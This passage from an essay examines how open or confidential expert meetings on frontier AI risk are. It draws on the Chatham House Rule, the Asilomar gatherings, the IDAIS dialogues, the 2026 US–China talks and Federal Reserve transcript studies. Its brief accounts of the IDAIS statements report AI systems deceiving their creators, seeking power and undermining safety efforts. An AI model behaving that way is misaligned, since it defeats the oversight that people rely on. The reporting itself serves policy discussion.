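# Openness and confidentiality in expert meetings on frontier AI risk

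## What can be open or closed in an expert meeting

Expert meetings on frontier AI risk bring together researchers, company staff, officials and others. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which a small number of companies build. Some meetings are invitation-only workshops of a few dozen people, while others are government summits with hundreds of delegates and a press room. Their results reach lawmakers and regulators as reports, joint statements and private advice. Organisers differ widely in how much of the discussion they let outsiders see, and few researchers have studied what difference this makes in AI meetings. Much of the evidence comes from older disputes over recombinant DNA, nuclear arms, mad cow disease, bird flu research, climate and Covid-19, and it only partly applies to AI.

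### Five separate choices

A meeting can be open in one respect and closed in another, because its organisers decide five things separately: whether the list of participants is public, whether outsiders can learn who said what (attribution), whether journalists or members of the public can attend, what record to keep and when to release it, and what text to publish.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts. They recommend keeping who said what confidential, but are undecided about whether the participant list should be private. A private list lowers the political risk of attending and keeps one controversial guest from discrediting the rest, but it also denies participants the credibility of being seen to work on safety. They suggest that organisers consider publishing a readout,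 a short account of the meeting, afterwards, and note that it may attract less attention if the people behind it are unnamed. As a compromise, they suggest publishing some of the names and saying openly that others are missing. They do not think organisers could, or should, hide the list from governments.

Meetings can restrict attribution to different degrees. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, holds most of its own events on the record. It sometimes invokes the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else attended. Where the Rule is not strict enough, it can take an event off the record altogether. Whether to admit journalists is a separate decision. A reporter may attend and agree not to name speakers, or accept an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. A meeting without reporters may still post videos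 of its talks a month later.

Outsiders tend to notice a meeting's record least, though it can matter for decades. In June 1972 ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. One of them, Cordell Green of Stanford, wrote an outline of the discussion that stayed unpublished. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from this outline and other archival papers. The group discussed loss of control over systems too complex to understand, tools for political megalomaniacs, and cut-throat international competition. The joint conclusion the group signed was reserved and committed nobody to further work. Until the papers surfaced, outsiders could not compare it with the more alarming discussion that preceded it. An earlier history had also reported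 that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, refused to come, but the papers place him there as an expert speaker.

Policymakers often see only the published text. It may be a readout, a chair's summary that participants need not endorse, or a text that everyone signs.

### Four common formats

A closed convening is an invitation-only meeting with no press and no public record of what people said. At a meeting under the Chatham House Rule, participants may later share what was said but may not identify the speakers or anyone else who attended. A press-attended summit is a large official meeting at which accredited journalists see some sessions; the Bletchley summit of 2023 brought this format to frontier AI. A consensus statement is a published text that participants or signatories jointly endorse, usually drafted in meetings or exchanges that outsiders do not see.

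The table gives the usual settings, from which individual organisers often depart.

| Choice | Closed convening | Chatham House Rule meeting | Press-attended summit | Consensus statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant list | Usually private, sometimes public in part | Participants may not reveal it | Public for countries and organisations, less often for every individual | Signatories public, drafters often unnamed |
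| Attribution | None outside the room | Content may travel, names may not | Public speeches only | All signatories share the whole text |
| Press and public | Absent | Usually absent | Journalists at some sessions | No session to attend; journalists may get the text early under embargo |
| Record and release | Private notes or none | Notes without names, often unpublished | Speeches and video at once, closed sessions seldom | Drafts and comments usually unpublished |
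| Published text | None, or a readout | None, or a report without names | Joint declaration or chair's summary | The statement itself |

A single event can also combine open and closed formats. A closed meeting may end in a public statement, and a summit may hold a private session between two televised ones. Readers can therefore infer very little about how a final text was produced from the fact that it is public.

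### Why frontier AI makes the choice hard

A few companies hold much of the evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve developers and found that three commit to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments. Most only list the kinds of risk they cover. Seven scored 25 per cent or less on sharing information with governments and other outside bodies. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may share more than it has promised. Still, a meeting may be one of the few places where a regulator or independent researcher can hear about a failed test or a weak safeguard, and the person able to describe it probably works for a company with reasons to keep it private.

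Some technical details are dangerous or commercially secret. Guest and colleagues warn that safety talks can spread know-how for building stronger systems, because the two subjects are so closely linked. This may speed up progress and leave less time for safety work, or a reckless developer may pick up the method. Companies that fear leaks to rivals may not send staff. Guest and colleagues suggest rules against sharing technical specifics, and a focus on conceptual questions. These concerns apply to what participants say and what organisers publish, and are no reason to hide who attended or who paid.

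Disclosure can also be partial. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on methods for estimating AI risk, recommends tiered transparency, in which some audiences see more than others. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Amazon's policy already provides for sharing information about threats with other developers and government agencies.

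The decisions also affect people who are not at the meeting. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account of an invitation-only conference in California, describes economists and others who were enthusiastic about teaching unemployed truck drivers in West Virginia to write software. The conference programme lists no speaker from a trade union. Truck drivers can hear such a discussion afterwards if a video is published, but they cannot take part in it.

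### Candor, capture, trust and accuracy

Four effects matter most in judging these choices, and none of them is easy to observe.

Participants in a meeting are candid when they say what they believe, including things that could hurt them to admit. The best evidence of candor would come from comparing what the same people said inside and outside the meeting, once a transcript is available, or from asking participants anonymously what they held back. An organiser's report that the discussion was frank is weak evidence, because the organiser chose the rules and cannot know what went unsaid.

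Capture means steering policy toward an industry's interests and away from the public's. Company staff may bring evidence that nobody else has, so their presence does not prove capture. More telling signs would be companies choosing the guests or writing the first draft, unwelcome options disappearing between drafts, and a final text that follows positions the companies had already taken. To check for these signs, an outsider needs to see the participant list, the funding sources and the drafts.

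Surveys can measure how much people outside the meeting trust it. The reaction of civil society (unions, rights groups, charities and other bodies that are neither government nor business) is a rougher measure. These groups may accept the result, ignore it or start a rival process. Trust can be misplaced, so an increase is good only if the process deserves it.

Checking a summary's accuracy requires comparing it with both what the participants believed and what later turned out to be true, because a summary can faithfully report a panel's mistaken views.

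### Private meetings before governments took part

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names the panel's 25 members and the 19 who met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference centre where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reports that the meeting was private and that some attendees first discussed it with other scientists and in interviews in July 2009. That month, six panel members presented highlights at IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference.

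The main text, the chairs' interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), followed in August. It described overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly, but the report does not give their names or number. The newspaper had led with the scientists' worries, whereas the chairs emphasised their optimism. Without a transcript, readers could not tell which account was closer to the discussion.

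The panel's judgement did not last long. In later slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general sentiment that there was "no high urgency for immediate action" and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Selman wrote that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds as progress appeared to accelerate. Holding the meeting in private may have had little to do with the misjudgement, since the panellists were all AI researchers and might well have said the same things in public.

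The next large meeting had more industry involvement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered AI developers and scholars in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked at Google, DeepMind or Microsoft. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) reports that the meeting excluded media and followed "Chatham House Rules", which the institute took to mean that it would not share anyone's talks or statements without permission. The stated purpose was candid and constructive discussion.

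Those terms are stricter than the actual Rule about sharing content and looser about revealing who attended. The Rule lets participants pass on content without asking but forbids them to reveal who else attended, yet the institute published the participants' names and a group photograph. It also posted the programme, with slides for 13 of the 17 listed talks. The four speakers without slides include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, perhaps only because they used none. An outsider who hears that a meeting was "under Chatham House rules" should still ask about each of the five choices.

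A public letter came out of this private meeting within a week. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, posted *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) on 11 January, reporting over 70 signatories. The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research on making AI systems do what people want, and eventually drew more than 11,000 signatures. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that on 15 January Musk announced $10 million for such research. So the public could see who supported the letter and where money would go, but not what objections, if any, participants had raised in the discussions.

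The institute's conference at Asilomar in January 2017 was even more open about its formal talks. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names the sponsors and about 160 participants. It also explains that under the "FrieNDA", a pun on non-disclosure agreement, the institute posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. Most speakers evidently gave it. By 2 February, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) offered video of a panel on superintelligence with Musk and Hassabis. The small-group discussions stayed closed, and Slate Star Codex reports a policy that discouraged reporting who said what.

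Participants worked on the Asilomar AI Principles in those groups. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted a list, revised it after surveying attendees, took comments from breakout groups and then polled everyone on each version. The final 23 principles each had support from at least 90 per cent of participants, but reactions to the process varied considerably. Slate Star Codex reported hearing of some people rolling their eyes at the exercise and of tables that "did everything short of come to blows". To its credit, the institute published at least one reservation. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming upper limits on AI capabilities but was bothered that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI.

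Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the Asilomar process restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control of AI governance. The invitation list did restrict public engagement, although speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union sat on panels. The claim about industry control is harder to establish because it requires evidence that companies changed the principles or the regulation that followed. The institute's account omits the competing versions of the principles that participants voted on. Blue and Hogan also put attendance at over 1,000, an error that anyone can correct from the published list.

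Private meetings continued after governments began holding AI summits in 2023, and some now routinely identify their participants. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety known as the Columbia Convening, thanks 28 participants by name and affiliation, including staff of Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere and the US AI Safety Institute.

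## The Chatham House Rule and private talks between rival countries

Organisers who promise confidentiality often invoke the Chatham House Rule, but some then apply different terms, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2015. Under the current wording in Chatham House's *Code of conduct*, participants are "free to use the information received" but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)" or of any other participant. Any group may adopt the Rule for all or part of a meeting.

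### What the Rule permits and forbids

Chatham House devised the Rule in 1927 to give speakers anonymity and revised it in October 1992 and 2002, according to an archived Wikipedia article. An older version, preserved in a guidance sheet called *The Chatham House Rule*, also forbade participants to say that they had received the information at that meeting. The sheet mentions the 1992 revision but no later one, so the institute probably dropped this ban in 2002. Participants may now name the meeting, which helps readers learn where a claim comes from but also makes it easier to work out who made it.

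The Rule is meant for people, such as safety researchers at AI companies, who might otherwise feel bound by loyalty to an employer, a government or a party. It restricts only what participants reveal about one another. They may repeat a remark to their employer, publish it without naming the speaker, or change their company's plans because of it.

Chatham House advises organisers to put the agreement in writing and to read the Rule aloud or send it out beforehand, because some participants may not understand it. Organisers may occasionally also need advice on competition law. This could matter when staff of rival AI companies meet, because a promise not to name speakers does not allow them to coordinate commercial decisions.

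Anyone who breaks the Rule at Chatham House faces a disciplinary procedure. The institute can send a warning letter, suspend a member or, in serious cases, end the membership at once, and the member then has 21 working days to appeal. Non-members may not be welcome at future events. The institute takes no responsibility for breaches at meetings that others host, and according to *The Chatham House Rule*, some organisations that use the Rule have no sanctions. At their meetings, an offender risks little more than a bad reputation and fewer invitations. It is also hard for the organisers to identify the offender if a journalist is protecting an anonymous source.

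### How a speaker can still be identified

The simplest failure is a leak, in which a participant tells a reporter or colleague who said what. But readers can also identify a speaker from notes that comply with the Rule if only a few people could have made a particular remark.

Suppose a workshop has 30 participants, two of whom work for AI companies, and the organiser has published the list. A reader who guesses at random which participant made a given remark has a 1 in 30 chance of being right, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose the notes record that a company cut short its safety testing before a launch. Only an insider is likely to know this, so if the reader assumes the speaker was one of the two company employees, the chance of a correct guess rises to 50 per cent. Even if the reader allows a 10 per cent chance that the remark came from one of the other 28, perhaps a former employee,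 the chance is still 45 per cent for each of the two.

A speaker's managers are much better placed to guess who made a remark, and they may also be the people most able to punish the speaker. A manager who recognises the launch knows which company the remark was about, and therefore which employee probably made it.

Organisers can reduce the risk that a speaker is identified, but each method has a drawback. If ten company employees attended, any of them could have made the same remark, but company employees would make up a third of the meeting. Keeping the attendance list private would force outsiders to guess who attended, but would also prevent them from checking the balance of interests. The note-taker could also write that "some developers shorten tests under deadline pressure", which would protect the speaker better but give a regulator much less information.

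The Rule can also be unfair even when everyone follows it. A company's policy staff may learn which regulations an official is considering and start preparing objections, while a trade union that was not invited hears nothing. A lobbyist may tell a minister that experts at a private meeting thought licensing unworkable, but the minister cannot find out who those experts were or whether they worked for companies that licensing would affect. Another participant who remembers the discussion differently can dispute the summary but cannot name the people who disagreed.

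Guest and colleagues suggest that the same anonymity may help a good safety proposal avoid controversy, because nobody knows who made it. This is plausible where people would reject an idea merely because it came from a rival country. It is less reassuring where the person who proposed the idea stands to profit from it, since outsiders would then have good reason to know who that person is.

### Why rivals talk in private

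Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between people from rival countries who speak for themselves and not for their governments. In track 1.5 dialogues, officials take part in an unofficial capacity. Participants in either can get into trouble at home. Guest and colleagues explain that some observers may see meeting a geopolitical adversary as treacherous, and that officials may suspect the participants of conducting foreign policy without permission.

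Confidentiality protects participants mainly from the press and political opponents, because their governments will probably know that they attended. This protection can still matter, because an official who privately values a scientist's advice may stop asking for it once the public has turned against the scientist. Confidentiality helps participants less if their government constrains what they say. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American participants, and note that this may affect both what the Chinese participants can say and how others interpret it.

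Privacy also makes it easier for participants to depart from official positions. Guest and colleagues draw on a 2015 handbook by Jones, an experienced organiser of track II talks, who recommends that the two sides analyse a dispute together instead of repeating their positions. In one of Jones's examples, each group believed that its own side's politics were complex and messy and the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. The deadlock broke when Jones pointed out the contradiction. Participants might well have hesitated to describe their own side's disarray in front of reporters.

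Other advice from track II practice concerns the setting. Guest and colleagues suggest neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, shared meals and excursions, and small working groups when the full meeting is stuck. Jones suggests that a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock between their countries' delegations because they do the same work. Most of this advice comes from practitioners who dealt with violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. They draw on long experience, but they did not compare confidential talks with similar open ones.

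### The Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences are the closest precedent that Guest and colleagues found for private talks on AI safety. From 1957, Soviet and Western scientists met there to talk about limiting nuclear weapons. The organisers presented the conferences as scientific meetings because they believed scientists could set national loyalties aside, at least for a time. The organising committee considered it essential that participants could speak in confidence, and a busy social programme gave them more chances to talk informally.

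Kraft and Sachse, historians whom Guest and colleagues cite, concluded that participants never managed to give up their national allegiances. Soviet scientists also had closer ties to their government than American scientists had to theirs. Still, the historians thought the ideal of a scientific community perhaps preserved enough goodwill to keep the project going when relations between the blocs were at their worst. Guest and colleagues write that international networks of experts seem to have helped countries cooperate on nuclear arms control. It is difficult to say how much private conversations contributed, because governments had their own reasons to limit nuclear weapons.

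The damage from political suspicion is easier to trace. Much of the money for the Pugwash conferences came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered biased towards communism, and this seems to have hurt their credibility in the United States. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided contact with Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Other groups kept their distance because they thought Pugwash too anti-communist. Visa problems kept some scientists from attending.

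Confidentiality may have made this suspicion harder to dispel. Sceptics who could not hear the discussion had to judge it by its funder and guests, and the organisers could not easily prove that Eaton's money had no influence. Guest and colleagues conclude that organisers of AI dialogues should seek money from foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish foreign policy. This is probably not enough for frontier AI, because governments controlled nuclear weapons but companies build the most capable AI systems. A dialogue with a politically neutral funder could still arouse suspicion if the money came from the industry.

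### Advice for organisers of AI dialogues

Guest, Aird and Heide give advice on attribution, participant lists and readouts in their guide, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published on 31 October 2023. They expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards.

Developers or officials in the United States may neglect safety measures because they assume that China will not take any, and people in China may make the same assumption about the United States. A public readout in which experts from both countries express the same concern gives each side some reason to doubt that assumption, which these private conversations cannot do. This only works if the readout identifies at least the kinds of people behind it.

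Guest and colleagues also warn that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways". They think the benefits outweigh this risk in unofficial talks among mostly technical experts, but that confidentiality may do more harm than good in other settings, such as meetings between governments. This distinction makes sense because officials can make commitments on behalf of citizens, who need to know what their representatives have offered, whereas a professor at a track II meeting cannot make commitments for anyone else.

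The guide rests on modest evidence. Its authors searched the literature unsystematically and chose three past cases: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They also drew on two practitioners' handbooks and their own knowledge of the field, but acknowledged that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues in particular. Their advice on confidentiality is therefore informed judgement, and they say organisers may have reason to depart from it.

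### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide, was soon able to put it into practice when he became head of the Safe AI Forum. The forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese, Western and other experts. The founders of the series were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

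The IDAIS series keeps much less secret than the Chatham House Rule would require. For the first four meetings, its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* names prominent participants, lists the signatories of each statement and summarises the discussions. It sets out no confidentiality terms and does not report who said what or who objected to what. The lists of signatories are not complete attendance lists. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting but did not sign its statement.

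The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the dialogue at Bletchley. The 19 signatories were mostly academics, joined by a few people from research organisations and an official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to keep uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

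The second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, produced a much more specific text. It proposed red lines, meaning kinds of AI system that nobody should develop. These included systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed it. So did the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

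On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, names Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai, as one of the executives. The organisers report that officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. The organisers are the only source for this, and officials can easily express enthusiasm out of politeness.

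The third statement, from Venice in September 2024, described AI safety as a global public good and focused on how governments could enforce the red lines. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), also from FAR.AI, participants spent three days on ways to prevent breaches. They proposed international agreements and institutions for emergencies, and more money for safety research and for ways to verify claims by developers and states. They also wanted developers to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. The statement in Noema suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards.

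Policymakers and other experts joined on the second day. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, was among them and signed the statement, as did a researcher at Anthropic, Zhipu AI's chief scientist and a senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator. The meeting was not purely track II, because serving officials were among the signatories. The published list doesn't show how much each signatory contributed to the text, or what the group gave up to reach agreement.

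The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems and the possibility of their escaping human control. The signatories said that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked governments to require safety evaluations, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They also called for systems that are safe by design and for red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. The signatories again included the Anthropic researcher, as well as a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. As in Beijing, the scientists then met senior officials and technology executives, but the organisers' account covers only what the scientists said.

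The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). All four founders attended, and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skills would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at evaluating them. Unlike most of the earlier recommendations, the cyberattack forecast has a deadline, so anyone can check it in 2027.

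At the dialogues, prominent Chinese and Western scientists have repeatedly agreed on public texts, even while their governments compete over AI. The dialogues have also given the scientists direct access to Chinese officials. It is less clear whether any government has changed its policy as a result. The organisers' page reports the meetings with officials, but no law or agreement that followed from them.

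Similar wording in an official speech would be weak evidence that the private dialogues had influenced a government. In September 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that AI development should always remain under human control, a central theme of the Shanghai statement. But Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that speakers at the United Nations Security Council had used almost the same words a day earlier. Bengio was one of them, so even if Xi was influenced, the influence may not have come through the private dialogues. The evidence would be stronger if a government adopted one of the dialogues' distinctive proposals, such as conditional market access, and an official involved in the decision explained where the idea came from.

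### The US–China government talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments now discuss AI directly, and the warning about confidentiality between governments applies to these talks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two countries planned their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration.

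US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. According to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, Bessent told journalists that evening that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed AI issues, so at first the public knew of the proposal only from the American side. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, added that chip export controls were not part of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

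China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that it had held a dialogue on AI with the United States. The same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Roytburg took this as a sign that the administration's public position did not fully match its private diplomacy. Private talks may have let officials explore an alert channel between the governments that the president was not ready to promote, but the proposal was not secret, since Bessent had described it to reporters four days earlier. Trump could also support the channel while rejecting regulation, because it places no new limits on American companies.

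The US and Chinese governments announced an agreement on AI after Xi's state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two texts, which are nearly identical. Both establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House used "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China kept the term AI and said "in November". Because each government published its own version, outsiders could at least check that both had described the same agreement, which they cannot do when a single organiser issues the only readout.

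The texts reveal much less about how the channel would work. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it, how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one. Without these details, outsiders could not judge whether the channel would be much use in an emergency, or whether a government could stay silent about an embarrassing failure without breaking the agreement.

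The two governments said slightly more about their plans in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing AI models. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks.

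## Whether confidentiality makes experts more candid

Organisers often defend closed meetings by arguing that experts speak more honestly when outsiders cannot hear them. The best test of this claim comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. They then came better prepared, but they also asked fewer questions and disagreed less often with their chairman.

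An expert who knows that outsiders will read a meeting's record may study the data beforehand and argue more carefully, which economists call the discipline effect. The same expert may also hide doubts and side with the majority, or exaggerate a disagreement to look clever. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) explain that experts who are unsure of their own ability tend to conform, while those who are sure of it may exaggerate their disagreements. These pressures should be strongest early in a career, when outsiders still know little about the expert.

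### Why an expert might stay silent

In 2005 the economist Andrea Prat modelled an expert whose superior can see what the expert does. If the superior expects any capable expert to recommend caution, an expert whose private evidence points the other way can still look capable by doing so, and the superior never learns of the evidence.

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models committees whose members care about their reputations. In the model, members present a united front to the outside world. They may also distort what they tell one another if their preferences differ greatly from those of the member with the deciding vote, so even in theory confidentiality does not guarantee candor.

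Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) give a simple version of the argument in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*. Suppose a committee has two members, each with a 50 per cent chance of being competent. Competent members always read the situation correctly, so two of them never disagree. Incompetent members guess, and are right half the time. Outsiders who see the two members disagree should lower their estimate of the chance that each is competent to 33 per cent, and raise it to 60 per cent if they see them agree. Both members therefore gain by appearing to agree, whatever they really think.

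Without their technical detail, these models suggest that an expert with an unwelcome opinion speaks up only if

*p × B > the sum, over all audiences, of a × C*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking changes the decision, and *B* is how much the expert values the better decision. For each audience, *a* is the chance that it learns who spoke, and *C* is what the expert would then lose. If an audience rewards dissent, *C* is negative, and the expert may voice more disagreement than they feel.

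Confidentiality makes it harder for the public to learn who said what, but colleagues in the room still know. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, therefore treat a member's reputation among colleagues separately from the member's reputation outside the committee.

The assumption that competent experts agree does not describe the field of AI well. Some of its most distinguished researchers disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, so an outsider has little reason to take disagreement as a sign of incompetence. This should make it easier for an academic to dissent at an AI meeting, but it does not help a company employee who mainly worries about the employer's reaction.

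### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members when every seat is filled: the Federal Reserve's seven governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later applied the same rule to new ones.

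Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication. Such comparisons are rare because private meetings seldom leave a full record. The members also had not chosen the change, so it did not result from a desire for a different kind of discussion. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

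Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this warning on meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate and then ask for the other members' views, so the researchers could record whether each member voiced disagreement. Members became less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even after the researchers allowed for economic conditions and inflation forecasts.

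Swank and colleagues counted disagreements among voting members in the same data. They left out 1993 because it is unclear when that year members learned of the transcripts.

| Voting members | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Voiced disagreements with the chairman | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| of which by regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
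| Formal votes against | 35 | 13 | −63% |

Voiced disagreement fell from about 15 per cent of opinions to 8 per cent. This is a large relative drop, but it amounts to 21 fewer disagreements over 32 meetings. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, object that disagreement was already low and that new, more moderate members had joined. They add that Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement.

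### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues accounted for turnover by following only the 19 members who were serving when the news came out, for up to four years before and after. They examined two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the economy, largely from work they have done in advance. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal. The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software that sorts vocabulary into topics to see how broad a range of topics each member covered and how closely those topics matched the other members'.

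In the policy discussion after 1993, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members cited 45 per cent more numbers there and 53 per cent more in the discussion of the economy. Meade and Stasavage described the same shift on VoxEU, an economics website, with frequent off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions before 1993 and more prepared statements afterwards. Editing may explain some of the drop in statements, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and editors may have removed short interjections.

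A before-and-after comparison could also pick up other changes of the period, such as a different economy or a new fashion for technical argument. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Anything that affected both groups equally would cancel out, but worries about reputation should affect newcomers more.

The next table compares a newcomer with a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. Each figure is the newcomer's change after 1993 minus the colleague's, as a percentage of the pre-1993 average for all members.

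| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Range of topics | Less like colleagues' | Narrower, and on one measure more like colleagues' |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Hansen and colleagues found both better preparation and conformity because they looked at both parts of the meeting. Preparation shows when members present their own analysis, and conformity shows when they have to answer the chairman. Meade and Stasavage measured only disagreement with the chairman's proposal, so their test could detect conformity but not better preparation.

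As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false date, October 1990, and found almost none of the differences. This suggests that newcomers had probably not been diverging from veterans before the transcripts became known.

The finding about dissent is weaker than the rest. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate that member's chance of dissenting. When they used the record of voiced disagreement instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

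To judge which effect mattered more, the researchers also examined how well the topics newcomers raised predicted what others discussed later. They predicted it better after 1993, and newcomers' influence on Greenspan's topics at the next meeting rose by between 2 and 12 per cent relative to veterans, depending on the measure. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity, but they do not claim that monetary policy improved. Their method tracks only topics, and Greenspan could take up a newcomer's topic while rejecting the argument.

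### Less disagreement is not always worse

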